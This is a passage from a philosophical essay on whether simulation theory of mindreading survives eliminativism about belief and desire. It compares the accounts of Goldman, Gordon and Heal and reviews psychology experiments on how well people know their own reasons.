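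If we predict other people by simulating them, eliminativists can accept that our predictions succeed and explain the success by similarity. *Does simulation theory really involve simulation?* distinguishes simulation from other ways of finding things out on the grounds that it succeeds, other than by accident, only if the simulating process reflects significant aspects of the process it simulates. Our success would then be good evidence that other people's decision systems resemble our own, but it would not show what kind of states those systems take as input.

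Ramsey comes close to this point. He describes both the decision system with misdescribed inputs and the argument from predictive success, but he discusses them separately and does not use one against the other. *Attitude and image, or, what will simulation theory let us eliminate?* takes a different approach, arguing that Gordon's version of simulation theory supports the eliminativist claim that attitudes are not fundamental to human thinking, since the theory has no use for attitudes as separate things. But Gordon still relies on imagination, pretending and seeing one thing as another, so his theory gives no support to eliminativists who hope to do without all such notions.

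Barker draws the opposite conclusion. In *Computer Modeling and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, he worries that if folk psychology is an inborn theory, it may be a bad one that we can never get rid of. After centuries of schools teaching Newton's physics, most people still feel that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving, and evolution may have left us with an equally mistaken psychology. He thinks simulation offers a way out. A simulator's mind works as if it contained principles about beliefs and desires, for example that people tend to look for a thing where they think it is. But these principles only describe how the simulator's own mind runs, so Barker concludes that they "cannot be radically misguided".

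He wrote a computer program, ProtoThinker, to show the difference. One version predicts what a person believes by running its own rules of inference off-line. Another makes the predictions with a separate module that has its own copy of the rules. A programmer could alter that module until its theory of belief had nothing in common with how the rest of the program reasons. This can't happen in the version that simulates, because it has only one set of rules.

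Barker is right that a simulator's working principles must fit the simulator. But the principle that fits Ben is an inequality in a, b and c, which doesn't involve wanting or believing. ProtoThinker's principles are about beliefs because Barker built it to store statements and draw conclusions from them. To get from the working principles to our concepts, he adds that the concepts children acquire will mirror the relations among their actual mental states. That claim fails in Ramsey's scenario. Barker also says that practised mindreaders come to rely on principles learned from experience and conversation, and those can be false like any other learned generalisations.

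Another of Barker's examples supports his view more strongly. Carol is taking a maths test and thinks the word "five" stands for the number 9. Anyone who knows this can predict that she will say five plus two is eleven, by taking what Carol thinks and doing the sum themselves. We could hardly be so exact unless something in Carol corresponded to the thought that "five" means 9. Ben can predict Anna just by imagining a knock. But if he does better after hearing that she thinks it's the landlord, that description must give him accurate information about how to set his inputs. So eliminativists can't credit all our success to similarity. When a prediction depends on being told what someone believes, its success is some evidence for a state at least roughly like the one described.

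Ben can predict Anna only if the facts affect her roughly as they affect him. If she gives c a weight of 1.2, she hears the same knock and stays in her chair. An entry on simulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that similarity matters: when we explain what someone does by pointing to the world we share with her, we presume that she has access to the same facts, but we needn't presume that she is like us inside. This may be a good description of what Ben is thinking about, since he is attending to the knock and not to Anna's decision system, but his prediction still depends on her being similar to him.

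### Four ways to lack a belief-desire structure

Lacking a belief-desire structure could mean at least four things, some of which undermine talk of beliefs and desires more than others. Anna and Ben lack one in one particular sense.

People may have the right sort of states, but the words "belief" and "desire" may group them badly. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued this about "emotion", which he thinks lumps together automatic reactions such as fear, states such as jealousy that depend much more on thought, and states shaped by a culture. Edouard Machery made a similar case against the psychologists' term "concept". If belief is like this, what we say about Anna may well be true, because she is in one of the kinds of state we call beliefs. But psychologists will find few laws that hold of beliefs in general, and might do better to drop the word. Ramsey thinks we shouldn't call this eliminativism.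 Doctors have dropped the word "consumption", although the patients they applied it to did have tuberculosis. Others doubt that psychologists should drop "belief", since they still use "memory" and "inference", which also cover very different things.

Another possibility is that people store what they know and want together, with no separate state for each belief or desire, as in some of the network models that Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon discussed in 1990. Lincoln could still have wanted to abolish slavery and thought that signing the Emancipation Proclamation would weaken the Confederacy, if that only means he was disposed to say and do the appropriate things. But historians also ask which of these led him to sign, and there might be no answer, because no state in him would correspond to one and not the other. Dennett and John Heil think folk psychology never required separate states,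 in which case we would have to give up very little of it. If they are wrong, we could still describe people by their beliefs and desires but would have to give up many of our explanations of what they do.

Anna and Ben illustrate a third possibility, in which there are separate states but no division between belief and desire. Nichols and colleagues note that cognitive scientists distinguish beliefs from desires by their functions and therefore tend to posit separate components for them. In Anna, a knock and a lonely week both act on the same state, a. Suppose she learns that the knock was next door. If she has beliefs and desires, she stops believing that she has a visitor but wants company as much as before, so she may well ring a friend. If the news lowers a, and a also governs whether she rings people, she will be less likely to ring anyone. In that case, explanations that cite a belief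 and a desire would be false of her, though we could perhaps replace them with explanations that cite a single mixed attitude.

Finally, our inner states may have no content. Beliefs are about things, including things that don't exist, and they can be false. Alexander Rosenberg argues that inner states are not like this, and Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue the same about most inner states. All three allow that a state may vary with something outside the person, as *a* varies with the loudness of the knock. But a thermometer's reading varies with the temperature, and we don't think the thermometer has a false belief when it reads too high. If nothing in Anna is about her door, then nothing in her is the belief that someone is there, and the same goes for every other attitude we ascribe to her. This would come closest to what eliminativists predict. Many philosophers are trying to show how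 content could arise from natural facts, such as what a state correlates with or its biological function. If they succeed, this argument against belief fails, though the other possibilities would remain.

### Would predictable people have beliefs anyway?

Dennett would say that Anna and Ben may have beliefs after all. On his view, something has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent and attributing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. Its internal workings matter only insofar as they affect whether these predictions succeed. Ramsey describes beliefs of this kind as real but abstract, not something cognitive scientists could find or fail to find in the brain. If Dennett is right, discovering that our decision systems run on a, b and c would not show that we lack the beliefs we thought we had.

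Simulation can predict behavior without attributing beliefs, so it is not the kind of prediction Dennett has in mind. If my washing machine is the same model as yours, I can predict when yours will start to spin by switching mine on at the same time. Nobody would conclude that the machines have beliefs, because I didn't attribute any to yours to make the prediction. Ben predicts Anna in the same way. Suppose that after a lonely week Anna's a is 1 although nobody has knocked, while b is 0.5 and c is 0.25, as before. Her sum is 0.65 and she goes to the door. Ben will predict this because he does the same thing himself. Someone who asked what a rational person would do, with no reason to think anyone was outside, would probably get it wrong.

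To find out whether Anna has beliefs in Dennett's sense, we would need to see how well someone could predict her by treating her as rational, without using himself as a model. This is hard to test on real people, because any human predictor could also simulate them with his own mind. Real people might still pass the test. But Dennett, like Toon, takes beliefs to be patterns in what a person does, so he too would have to give up the simulation theorists' description of what the decision system takes as input.

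### Can anyone consistently say there are no beliefs?

C. D. Broad complained in 1925 that people who deny that mental states exist have to suppose that the rest of us are misjudging, and a misjudgement is itself a mental state. Lynne Rudder Baker, Paul Boghossian and others have made similar objections. The usual form, which Toon compared with the objection to fictionalism, is that one must believe there are no beliefs in order to assert it.

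Eliminativists reply that the sentence "There are no beliefs" does not contradict itself. They say that asserting it could involve a contradiction only for someone who already accepts the folk psychology they reject, so they accuse the critic of begging the question. The Churchlands parodied the objection with a vitalist who argues that, since only vital spirit keeps us alive, anyone who denies that it exists must be dead and so can't be saying anything.

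The charge of begging the question seems fair, but eliminativists still need to explain what people do when they assert something, if they are not expressing a belief. Until they do, it is hard to know what to make of their claim. However, a person can accept that successful simulation is no evidence for beliefs without being an eliminativist. She may be sure on other grounds that she has many beliefs, and she can say so without seeming to contradict herself.

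Boghossian's more sophisticated version concerns content. He argues that any reason for denying that thoughts have content is an equally good reason for denying that sentences have it. Eliminativists who accept this have to say that no sentence is true or false, while also saying that sentences about content are false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that Boghossian assumes that the meaning of a sentence lies in the conditions under which it would be true, which many eliminativists deny. They admit that eliminativists would then need a different theory of meaning, but they think this makes eliminativism implausible, not incoherent. Even if Boghossian is right, he has refuted only people who deny all content. Somebody could still hold that Anna's states are about the knock and the door but don't divide into beliefs and desires.

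## What Goldman, Gordon and Heal each assume about the simulator's own mind

Ben can predict that Anna will go to the door even if neither of them has beliefs. But he also says that she thought someone was there, and simulation theorists disagree about what he must know about his own mind to say this. On Goldman's account, he has to recognise his own mental states and assign them to her. Gordon thinks he need only attend to the door. Heal thinks he has to follow Anna's thinking about the door, and that it doesn't matter how his brain does this. If people turned out to have no belief-desire structure, that would therefore damage some of these accounts more than others.

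### Goldman: looking inward first

When Ben simulates Anna, he ends up with a pretend intention to go to the door. On Goldman's account, he must recognize it as an intention to go to the door before he can assign it to her. Michael (2009) explains in *What is Folk Psychology and Who Cares?* that Goldman's simulator needs mental concepts twice, once to choose the inputs and again to classify the resulting state.

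Goldman thinks that Ben classifies his own states by introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* compares this with an argument of John Stuart Mill's. Mill noticed that in his own case a change in his body led to a feeling, which led to outward behaviour. In other people he could observe only the bodily change and the behaviour, so he supposed that a feeling like his own came between them. Philosophers used to object that Mill was generalising from a single case. Goldman replied that knowledge requires only a reliable method, and that simulation may be one. Carruthers, in *Simulation and Self-knowledge*, grants that this answers the objection, though he rejects the rest of Goldman's account.

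The reply works better for Ben's predictions than for his labels. We can check whether his predictions are reliable by watching what Anna does, but correct predictions don't show what kind of states produced them.

### What does the simulator recognise her states as?

Carruthers asks what Goldman's simulator recognises a belief *as*. She might recognise it as a state with a certain causal role, one that perception tends to produce and that combines with desires to produce action. But then she is using a theory of how minds work, which would make Goldman a theory-theorist. The only alternative Carruthers can see is that the simulator recognises a belief by how it feels.

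In 1989, Goldman looked for a middle position, writing that we must get the main elements of our mental concepts from our own case, but that the relations of mental states to one another, to perception and to action might also contribute. Carruthers found this "wholly unconvincing". He argued that if knowing those relations is part of having the concept of belief, the concept is theoretical, and that if we learn them later, the concept must fundamentally be an ability to recognise a feeling. By 1993, Goldman had accepted that mental states such as belief have intrinsic qualities that we can introspect.

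This is plausible for pains and tickles, but it is unclear how judging that today is Tuesday feels different from judging that it is Wednesday. Goldman can say that a stored belief has no feeling of its own and that we recognise it only when it surfaces as a conscious judgement. But there is no limit to the judgements a person can make, and we could hardly have a separate ability to recognise each one. Carruthers offers Goldman some help by suggesting that if conscious thinking consists of imagining sentences, we could recognise a thought by the familiar feel of its words, even if we had never before wondered whether there was a dragon on the roof.

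Sentences don't match thoughts one to one. A man may predict that he will fall asleep if the party is boring, or he may intend to. The same words go through his head in both cases, and Carruthers doubts that they feel different. Conversely, "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman was bitten by the dog" sound different in the head but express the same judgement.

Carruthers also objects that nobody can tell from a feeling what it will cause. Before a child could predict anyone, she would have to discover what she usually does after having certain feelings, and work out from many such discoveries which feelings cause which. At first she could explain only that this feeling and that feeling caused another feeling. Goldman's own objection to theory-theorists, that children working alone would hardly all arrive at the same laws, would then apply to him. He could say that children are born knowing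 what these feelings cause, but that would give them an innate theory of the mind, which is what Carruthers thinks they have.

If Goldman is right, children should be able to ascribe beliefs to themselves before they can ascribe them to others, whereas theory-theorists expect both abilities to appear together. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman found that children who fail the test about Maxi's chocolate also fail when asked about a false belief they held earlier. Carruthers counts this in favour of theory-theory. But the psychologist Paul Harris, whose version of simulation theory is close to Goldman's, pointed out that recovering a belief one has given up may itself need simulation, because one has to set aside what one now believes. Davies found the evidence from children inconclusive.

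Goldman and Carruthers both later revised their views. By 2006, Goldman held that we classify our own states in an inner code that registers their introspectible properties, and that we may add theoretical knowledge afterwards. He also conceded that a simulator needs some theory to choose sensible pretend inputs. Carruthers had once allowed that we know our conscious judgements directly. Writing for the National Humanities Center in 2011, he argued that we know our own attitudes by interpretation, just as we know other people's, but with more to interpret, including inner speech and visual images. He concluded that there are hardly any kinds of conscious attitude. If so, Goldman's simulator would find almost none of the conscious attitudes she is looking for. Rimkevičius (2020) describes the question as still widely debated, with Goldman, Nichols and Stich holding that we have a special capacity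 for recognising our own states.

### Can simulation give us the concept of belief?

Goldman never claimed that simulation alone could explain what a belief is, since he thought it too fallible. If having a belief consisted in a simulator ascribing it to you, a careless simulator could give Anna the belief that someone is at the door just by making a mistake.

Davies makes a similar argument about having the concept of belief. Suppose that having it means judging that Anna believes something whenever simulating her leads one to pretend to believe it. Ben could then apply the concept exactly as it requires and still be wrong about Anna because he simulated her badly. Davies is not sure that this settles the matter, since perhaps we could say that Anna believes whatever a perfect simulation of her would lead one to pretend to believe. He leaves open whether anyone can say what a perfect simulation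 is and explain in the same terms why real ones go wrong.

Davies also relies on P. F. Strawson's requirement that "believes that penguins waddle" mean the same thing when Ben says it of himself and when he says it of Anna, even though he finds out about his own beliefs and hers in different ways. Goldman can meet this requirement by saying that Ben learns what belief is from his own case and then attributes the same thing to Anna. But then, if Ben is wrong about what he finds in himself, he will be wrong about her too.

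If Carruthers is right that simulators need a theory to have the concept of belief, then the simulation reply to eliminativists fails even if we make all our predictions by simulation. The concept that simulators use to describe what they have done would still depend on the theory that eliminativists attack.

### If Goldman's labels are wrong

Suppose Ben's decision system runs on a, b and c. He hears a knock, introspects, finds that a is strong, and calls it the belief that someone is at the door. How wrong he is depends on what he means by "belief". If he means a state with the causal role that Carruthers describes, he has no such belief, because nothing in him plays that role.

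If Goldman means a state that feels a certain way, his claim is harder to refute. People could recognise heat by how it feels long before physicists understood it, and when physicists gave up the idea that heat is a fluid called caloric, nobody concluded that nothing was hot. Similarly, if "belief" just means whatever feels this way, a discovery about the state's causes and effects wouldn't show that there are no beliefs. The claim that beliefs have a distinctive feel is the part of Goldman's account that Carruthers finds hardest to believe, but it may also be Goldman's best defence against eliminativism.

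This defence saves very little, however. In a lonely week, Ben's state a can be just as strong when nobody has knocked, and presumably it feels the same. So he can't tell from the feeling that the state is about a visitor, or that the knock brought him to the door. He could justifiably say that he has beliefs, but not most of the things people want to say with the word. Goldman's later view, that we first recognise a state and then add theoretical knowledge about it, leads back to Stich's problem of how much of that knowledge can be wrong before the word stops referring to anything.

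### Gordon: asking about the world

Gordon thinks that Ben needs neither introspection nor an inference from himself to Anna. Suppose somebody asks Ben whether he believes that Neptune has rings. He asks himself whether it does and, if so, says that he believes it, without searching his mind for a belief about Neptune. Gordon calls this an ascent routine, because Ben moves up from a statement about the planet to a statement about himself. Gareth Evans had described the procedure in 1982, and he warned that a person could master it without fully understanding what "I believe" means. Gordon agrees, because a child who mechanically puts "I believe that" in front of her assertions doesn't yet know what she is saying about herself.

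On Gordon's account, a simulator comes to understand belief by simulating other people. When Ben pretends to be Anna, he uses "I" to refer to her. If he says "There's someone at the door" within the pretence, he has represented what she believes without first finding a belief in himself. Carruthers points out that Ben still has to leave the pretence and say "Anna believes that there's someone at the door." He suggests Gordon should say that simulators are just disposed to make this change of pronoun. The simulation will give the right result only if Ben is relevantly like Anna, but he needn't think about that. Sometimes he doesn't even have to pretend, as when a tornado is approaching both of them and he is already in her position.

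Goldman and others object that the routine works for belief but for hardly any other attitude. Ben can find out whether he believes that it will rain by considering the weather, but he can't find out this way whether he hopes that it will. Gordon's answer begins with what children say before they talk about their minds. A child who gets juice by saying "Juice!" can learn to say "I want juice" instead, without looking inward for a desire. In 2007, he argued that every attitude has a corresponding simpler utterance of this kind.

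*Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* proposes an "expressivist compromise" between Gordon's and Goldman's positions. Expressivists think that when someone says "I'm in pain", she is doing something more like groaning than reporting an observation. Davies imagines an extreme version, on which saying "I'm in pain" amounts to saying "Ouch", and saying that Anna is in pain amounts to saying "Ouch" while simulating her. This theory fails Strawson's requirement, because it doesn't treat "is in pain" as a description that could be true or false of anyone. Davies doesn't attribute it to Gordon, who sees that people must be able to regard their own present beliefs as possibly false. But he thinks Gordon has the same difficulty, because Gordon explains what we do when we ascribe beliefs but not what would make our ascriptions true.

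Jane Heal noticed that Gordon's account doesn't yet tell us what a belief ascription means when the speaker doesn't assert it. Suppose Ben says, "If Anna believes it's the landlord, she won't open the door." He isn't asserting that it's the landlord, even within a simulation of Anna. Gordon replies that Ben supposes, while simulating Anna, that it's the landlord, and then decides whether to open the door. He admits that this won't cover some cases, such as "Either Anna believes it's the landlord or she's asleep." Davies thinks the problem may be soluble, because we can also say "If, metaphorically, he's a wolf, then ..." without asserting that anybody is a wolf. If Gordon did manage without truth conditions for ascriptions, eliminativists couldn't say that our ascriptions are false, but Gordon couldn't say that they are true either, and most of us think that some of them are.

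### Facts and their awfulness

Stich and Nichols described the man with a burglar in his basement as feeding a pretend belief into his decision system. Gordon's description, which Davies quotes, doesn't mention a belief. The man imagines the sound of footsteps from the basement and asks himself, "What shall I do now?" His answer depends on the pretended fact that there is such a sound, the real fact that it would be unlikely without an intruder, and the real "awfulness" of there being an intruder. So he considers the way things are and how bad they would be, not the states of his own mind.

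Gordon's account gives eliminativists less to attack than Goldman's does. Gordon also treats the off-line decision system as an additional, though very plausible, hypothesis, so he could give up Goldman's description of its input. But the footsteps are only pretended, so they can affect the man's decision only if something in him stands in for them. Likewise, the awfulness of an intruder can affect it only if something in him registers how awful that would be. Gordon himself has remarked that a person's own mental states provide the input when he plans what to do. His description of the man's deliberation leaves these states out, but it doesn't show that the man could deliberate without them.

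Gordon could accept this and leave it to scientists to discover what the states are, even if they aren't beliefs and desires as we ordinarily understand them. But his description still separates facts from their value, much as the belief-desire structure separates how we take things to be from how we want them to be. Anna has no such division. Suppose a lonely week makes her go to the door although nobody has knocked, and some other part of her mind answers questions about the world. If we ask whether she believes anyone is there, she thinks about the door, remembers hearing nothing, and says no. She has followed the ascent routine correctly, even though she has already got up to go to the door.

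We can use the routine to work out what Anna would say about the world. We can also use it to work out why she acts as she does, but only if the part of her that answers questions is connected in the right way to the part that decides what she does. Gordon, like most people, assumes that it is, but nothing in his account guarantees it. If the assumption were false, he might still be right about what people do when they report their beliefs, but we couldn't rely on those reports to explain their actions.

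Carruthers similarly complains that Gordon is close to behaviourism, the view that talk of the mind is really talk about behaviour. On Gordon's account, he says, a child could come to think of a belief as whatever tends to make a person say certain things. Anna and Ben may well have beliefs in that sense, so eliminativists would find it hard to deny that beliefs exist. But the child could not learn of the thoughts that pass through her own mind before she acts, or that never lead to action, because a simulator works out what someone thought from what that person did.

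### Can imagination stay if attitudes go?

According to *Simulation Theory*, W. V. Quine called the ascription of attitudes such as belief an "essentially dramatic idiom", a kind of play-acting, and this encouraged him to think that attitudes should have no place in our account of what exists. Nigel Thomas's *Attitude and image, or, what will simulation theory let us eliminate?* is a reminder that someone has to do the play-acting. Gordon's simulators, for example, have to imagine, pretend and take up another person's perspective.

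Thomas thinks Gordon's theory supports the eliminativists' claim about attitudes, especially because Gordon has developed it into a general challenge to the view that thinking is computation with symbols. Eliminativists have argued in detail for their claim about attitudes, and it is their main reason for hoping that science will eventually let us do without everything mental, including the idea that any state is about anything, and that the mind-body problem will then disappear. Gordon's theory can't support this larger hope, because if we understand each other by imagining, then there is imagining, and an act of imagining is about something.

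The claim about attitudes seems less well supported than Thomas suggests. Gordon can explain how we understand people without assuming that attitudes exist, which removes one reason to believe in them, but it doesn't follow that people think without them. Ben might understand Anna by attending to her door, as Gordon says, even if his own thinking consisted entirely of beliefs and desires.

Whether we can eliminate attitudes but keep imagination depends on what imagination is. On the usual account, imagining gets its subject matter from attitudes. I can imagine a burglar because I already have beliefs and other thoughts about burglars. On that account, imagining would not be about anything if there were no attitudes. Thomas therefore offers his own "perceptual activity" theory, which connects imagery closely with perceiving and with seeing one thing as another. He thinks it can explain directly,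 and consistently with physics, how imagining comes to be about something. The mind-body problem then remains as a problem about imagination.

In *Against imagination*, Nanay adapts the familiar arguments against treating beliefs as building blocks of the mind to question imagination, though he says such arguments needn't lead to eliminativism about belief. If he is right, Gordon's simulators might still be said to imagine things, but psychologists might not find any single process that deserves the name. This would be awkward for Thomas, who uses imagination to explain what attitudes were once used to explain.

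### Heal: thinking about the same thing

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, thinks that Goldman and his opponents have been arguing about the wrong question. Suppose that I could disconnect my heart and feed it pretend inputs. To find out how fast a man's heart beats after he has climbed three flights of stairs, I give mine the inputs it would get from that climb, and the answer "120 beats a minute" comes to mind. My answers would depend on my heart's size, layout and muscle strength, just as a theory's conclusions depend on its separate principles. On the best account we have, all it takes to know a theory tacitly is that, for each of its principles, something in the person plays a corresponding part in producing her answers. I would therefore have a tacit theory of hearts just because I had a heart that I could consult. By the same reasoning, Goldman's simulator has a tacit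 theory of minds, and his dispute with theory-theorists disappears.

Davies had hoped to keep simulation from counting as the use of a tacit theory. He said that Ben imagines that someone is at the door, not "I believe that someone is at the door," and that a system that only takes in thoughts about doors couldn't contain a theory of belief. Heal replies that Ben begins with a thought about what Anna believes and ends with a thought about what she will do, whatever he imagines in between. The pattern connecting these thoughts is a pattern of thoughts about minds, and a theory-theorist will say that it shows a tacit theory at work.

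She adds that a theory of this kind seems bound to be true if other people's hearts are like mine. But my opinions about hearts could still be false. Aristotle thought the heart was the seat of perception, yet with a spare heart to use as a model he could have predicted a pulse as well as a cardiologist. Similarly, Ben could use his decision system to make accurate predictions even if his opinions about it were false.

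Heal would rather ask how a person's abilities are related. The abilities to ride a bicycle and to extract square roots are separate, since people can have either without the other. But the ability to think about what might be so extends the ability to think about what is so. If judging that it's raining would lead me to judge that the streets are wet, then wondering "What if it's raining?" will lead me to think that if it is, the streets are wet. Heal thinks our ability to think about other people's thoughts likewise extends our ability to think about the subject matter of those thoughts. She later called this kind of thinking co-cognition.

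To predict what someone who has lost her credit card will do, a theory-theorist needs a principle like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It lists her belief that something bad will follow unless she acts, her desire that it not happen, and the absence of any belief that acting would have worse results, and then ends with "etc., etc." According to Heal, nobody knows how to fill in the "etc." This is a version of what artificial intelligence researchers call the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of all the things a person knows are relevant to what she is doing now. If theory-theorists are right, we all solved this problem tacitly as young children. A co-cogniser doesn't need a general solution, because she can think about the lost card herself, and ringing the bank will occur to her as it would to the card's owner.

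Carruthers is a theory-theorist, but he accepts a limited role for simulation of this kind. If Anna thinks a brick is a cube, she will be surprised when it looks oblong from the other side. I can predict this by using my own concept of a cube, and it is hard to believe that I have also learned a separate theory of what people with that concept will expect. Heal, in turn, allows that people may know some general truths about the mind, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. She denies only that they use a theory to work out what particular beliefs will lead to. Her version still leaves the eliminativist a target, because those general claims are a small folk theory that could be false.

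### What co-cognition needs

Heal makes few assumptions about how the brain produces thought. She says that if it turned out to be "a great connectionist tangle inside our skulls", the usual dispute between theory and simulation might have no clear result, but this wouldn't show that people can't follow each other's reasoning. She also thinks it wouldn't matter much if different parts of the brain were active when people think about what is so and about what might be so. Her account is about what people can do, so she can accept that nobody has a separate inner state for each belief.

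Heal gives more weight to the difference between belief and desire. She treats believing that something is so and desiring that it be so as two uses of one ability to represent it, connected by their roles in action. A woman who wants to find her keys keeps looking until she believes she has found them. Heal argues that if people in general never recognised that they had got what they wanted, there would be no intelligently directed action, and nobody to have beliefs or desires.

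Anna is a hard case for Heal's account. When a visitor arrives, Anna stops wanting company because a falls, and a is the same state that made her go to the door. She stops looking for company without a separate belief that she now has it. Heal could say that a serves as both belief and desire, in which case Anna's beliefs and desires are less distinct than we supposed. Or she could say that Anna isn't acting intelligently at all, which seems too harsh, since Anna wouldn't have made the effort if company didn't help. Either way, Ben could still co-cognise with Anna about other things, such as whose knock it was and whether the landlord is due.

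Heal's account also covers less than Goldman's. She reserves co-cognition mainly for states whose contents are rationally connected, like the thoughts about the credit card. When people guess wrongly how much money they will want for a coffee mug, the amount they end up wanting doesn't follow from anything they think about mugs, so the mistake is a problem for Goldman's account but hardly for Heal's.

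A discovery that thoughts have no content would be much worse for Heal. She writes that what thoughts represent determines which thoughts they are and what they explain. If nothing in Anna represents the door, then she and Ben have no shared subject matter, and it makes no sense to say that he is following her reasoning. Goldman's simulator would still predict Anna correctly, since one decision system can resemble another even if neither is about anything. Heal can't give the same reply, because she has said that her account isn't about the mechanism.

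Heal might still have a reply, because she distinguishes what a person does from what goes on inside them. Hutto and Myin deny that most inner states have content, but they don't deny that people can talk about things in the world. If Anna can say that someone is at the door, and Ben can work out with her what follows, perhaps the content belongs to what they do together and no inner state needs to have any. Co-cognition would then be something like doing a sum with someone. This reply wouldn't work against somebody like Rosenberg, who denies that thoughts have content at all, unless Heal could show that speech has content independently of thought.

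Heal is also sympathetic to a bolder claim, that no future science could remove our need to simulate, because thoughts by their nature can't be fully treated by the methods of natural science. She doesn't claim to have made this plausible. Even if true, it would show only that we can't stop thinking of each other as having thoughts. An eliminativist could agree, since we also can't help seeing the sun go down, although it is the Earth that turns.

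### The three versions compared

The table takes four things that "no belief-desire structure" could mean and gives the likely effect on each version.

| If it turned out that ... | Goldman | Gordon | Heal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "belief" and "desire" group our states badly | The simulator's labels are too crude, but they apply to something. | Little changes, because ascribing a belief doesn't require picking out an inner state. | Little changes, because thoughts differ mainly by what they are about. |
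| we have no separate state for each belief or desire | Introspection can find separate states only if they appear as separate conscious judgements. | People can still report their beliefs, but there may be no answer to which one led them to act. | Little changes, as long as people still reason as they seem to. |
| we have separate states, but no division between belief and desire | The labels are false if they describe causal roles. If they describe feelings, they may be true but explain little. | Reports still show what people would say about the world, but may not show what moves them. | We can follow each other's reasoning about the facts, but we explain actions wrongly. |
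| our inner states have no content | Predictions still succeed, but no label of the form "the belief that ..." is true. | Asserting something within a simulation makes sense only if speech can have content when inner states don't. | Co-cognition is impossible, unless content belongs to what people say and do together. |

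## Experiments on how people know their own beliefs and reasons

Goldman's simulator has to recognise her own mental states before she can assign them to anyone else, and what Gordon's simulator says about herself has to fit what she does. On either account, people who are wrong about themselves will be wrong about others too. Psychologists have tested how well people know their own minds, but their experiments cover several kinds of mistake that are easy to confuse.

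Suppose Ben goes to his front door and says afterwards that he thought it was the landlord and wanted to get the rent over with. He could be wrong in three ways. First, he may have had that belief and that desire but gone to the door because he had spent a week without company, in which case he is wrong about the cause of his action. Second, he may have been expecting a parcel, in which case he is wrong about which belief he had. Third, his decision system may run on states a, b and c, none of which is a belief or a desire, in which case he is wrong to think he had any beliefs or desires. Eliminativists say that everybody makes the third mistake. The most famous experiments are about the first.

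### Stockings, detergent and a cold teacher

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe posing as consumer researchers in shops and asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether it had made a difference, virtually everybody said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. In another study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favoured the one on the right.

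In another study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to steer later answers. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

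People can also get cause and effect the wrong way round. The researchers filmed a college teacher with a European accent giving a warm interview and a cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who disliked him insisted that disliking him had not affected how they rated his accent, and said the accent had contributed to their dislike.

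People sometimes report influences that had no effect. The researchers gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown, and they cut a description of the messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how strongly the passage affected readers. But 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the passage's effect.

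Nisbett and Wilson concluded that we explain our own choices by picking out whatever in the situation seems a plausible cause, not by looking inward and finding the real one. Few people think that position affects the quality of stockings, so nobody mentions it. The Updike study supports this conclusion, because students who had never seen the crib description predicted that it would increase the effect, and their predictions closely matched the mistaken reports of those who had read it. On this view, we are often right about our reasons, but only because the plausible cause is often the real one.

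The results are also awkward for simulation theorists. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more people witness an emergency, the less likely any one of them is to help. When they described the experiments to other people and asked what they would do, everyone said that the presence of others would make no difference. As with the coffee mugs, either these people were not running their own decision systems on pretend inputs or they got the inputs wrong, since an accurate simulation should have predicted the effect.

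Nisbett and Wilson admit that some of the people they called mistaken may have been partly right. If a word pair raises the frequency of "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of those who said it after learning the pair would have said it anyway, and some of them may have said it because their mothers used it. The researchers also looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but this matters less than it might seem, because their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

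*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may have compared the four pairs, thought the last felt finest, and chosen it for that reason. If so, she is right to say that she chose it because it felt finest, though she doesn't know why it felt finest. This seems fair, but it doesn't defend the people who disliked the teacher, since they were asked how one judgement affected another and got it backwards.

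These studies give us no reason to doubt that the shoppers judged one pair to be the best, or that the students disliked the teacher. Nisbett and Wilson say that a person knows what she is attending to, and that almost all psychologists and philosophers would say she knows her own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. They think we mistake this knowledge of what is in our minds for knowledge of how our minds work.

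### Changed minds and unfrightened snake-phobics

Some of the older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson review suggest that people can be wrong about which attitudes they have. George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on thirty social issues, including busing, the policy of sending children to schools further away to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put the students in groups of three who agreed about busing and added a fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, who argued persistently for the other side. Most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it.

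The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned them that they would check the answers. A control group remembered accurately. The students who had originally favoured busing remembered having opposed it, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. No student reported that the discussion had changed his mind. These students were badly wrong about their earlier beliefs, but they may still have known what they believed by then.

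An experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray comes closer to showing a mistake about a present attitude. They showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes while playing sounds that the participants believed were their own heartbeats. The sounds sped up before an electric shock but not at pictures of snakes. These participants later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds were not their heartbeats. Yet their answers about how frightened they were of snakes showed no sign that they were less afraid.

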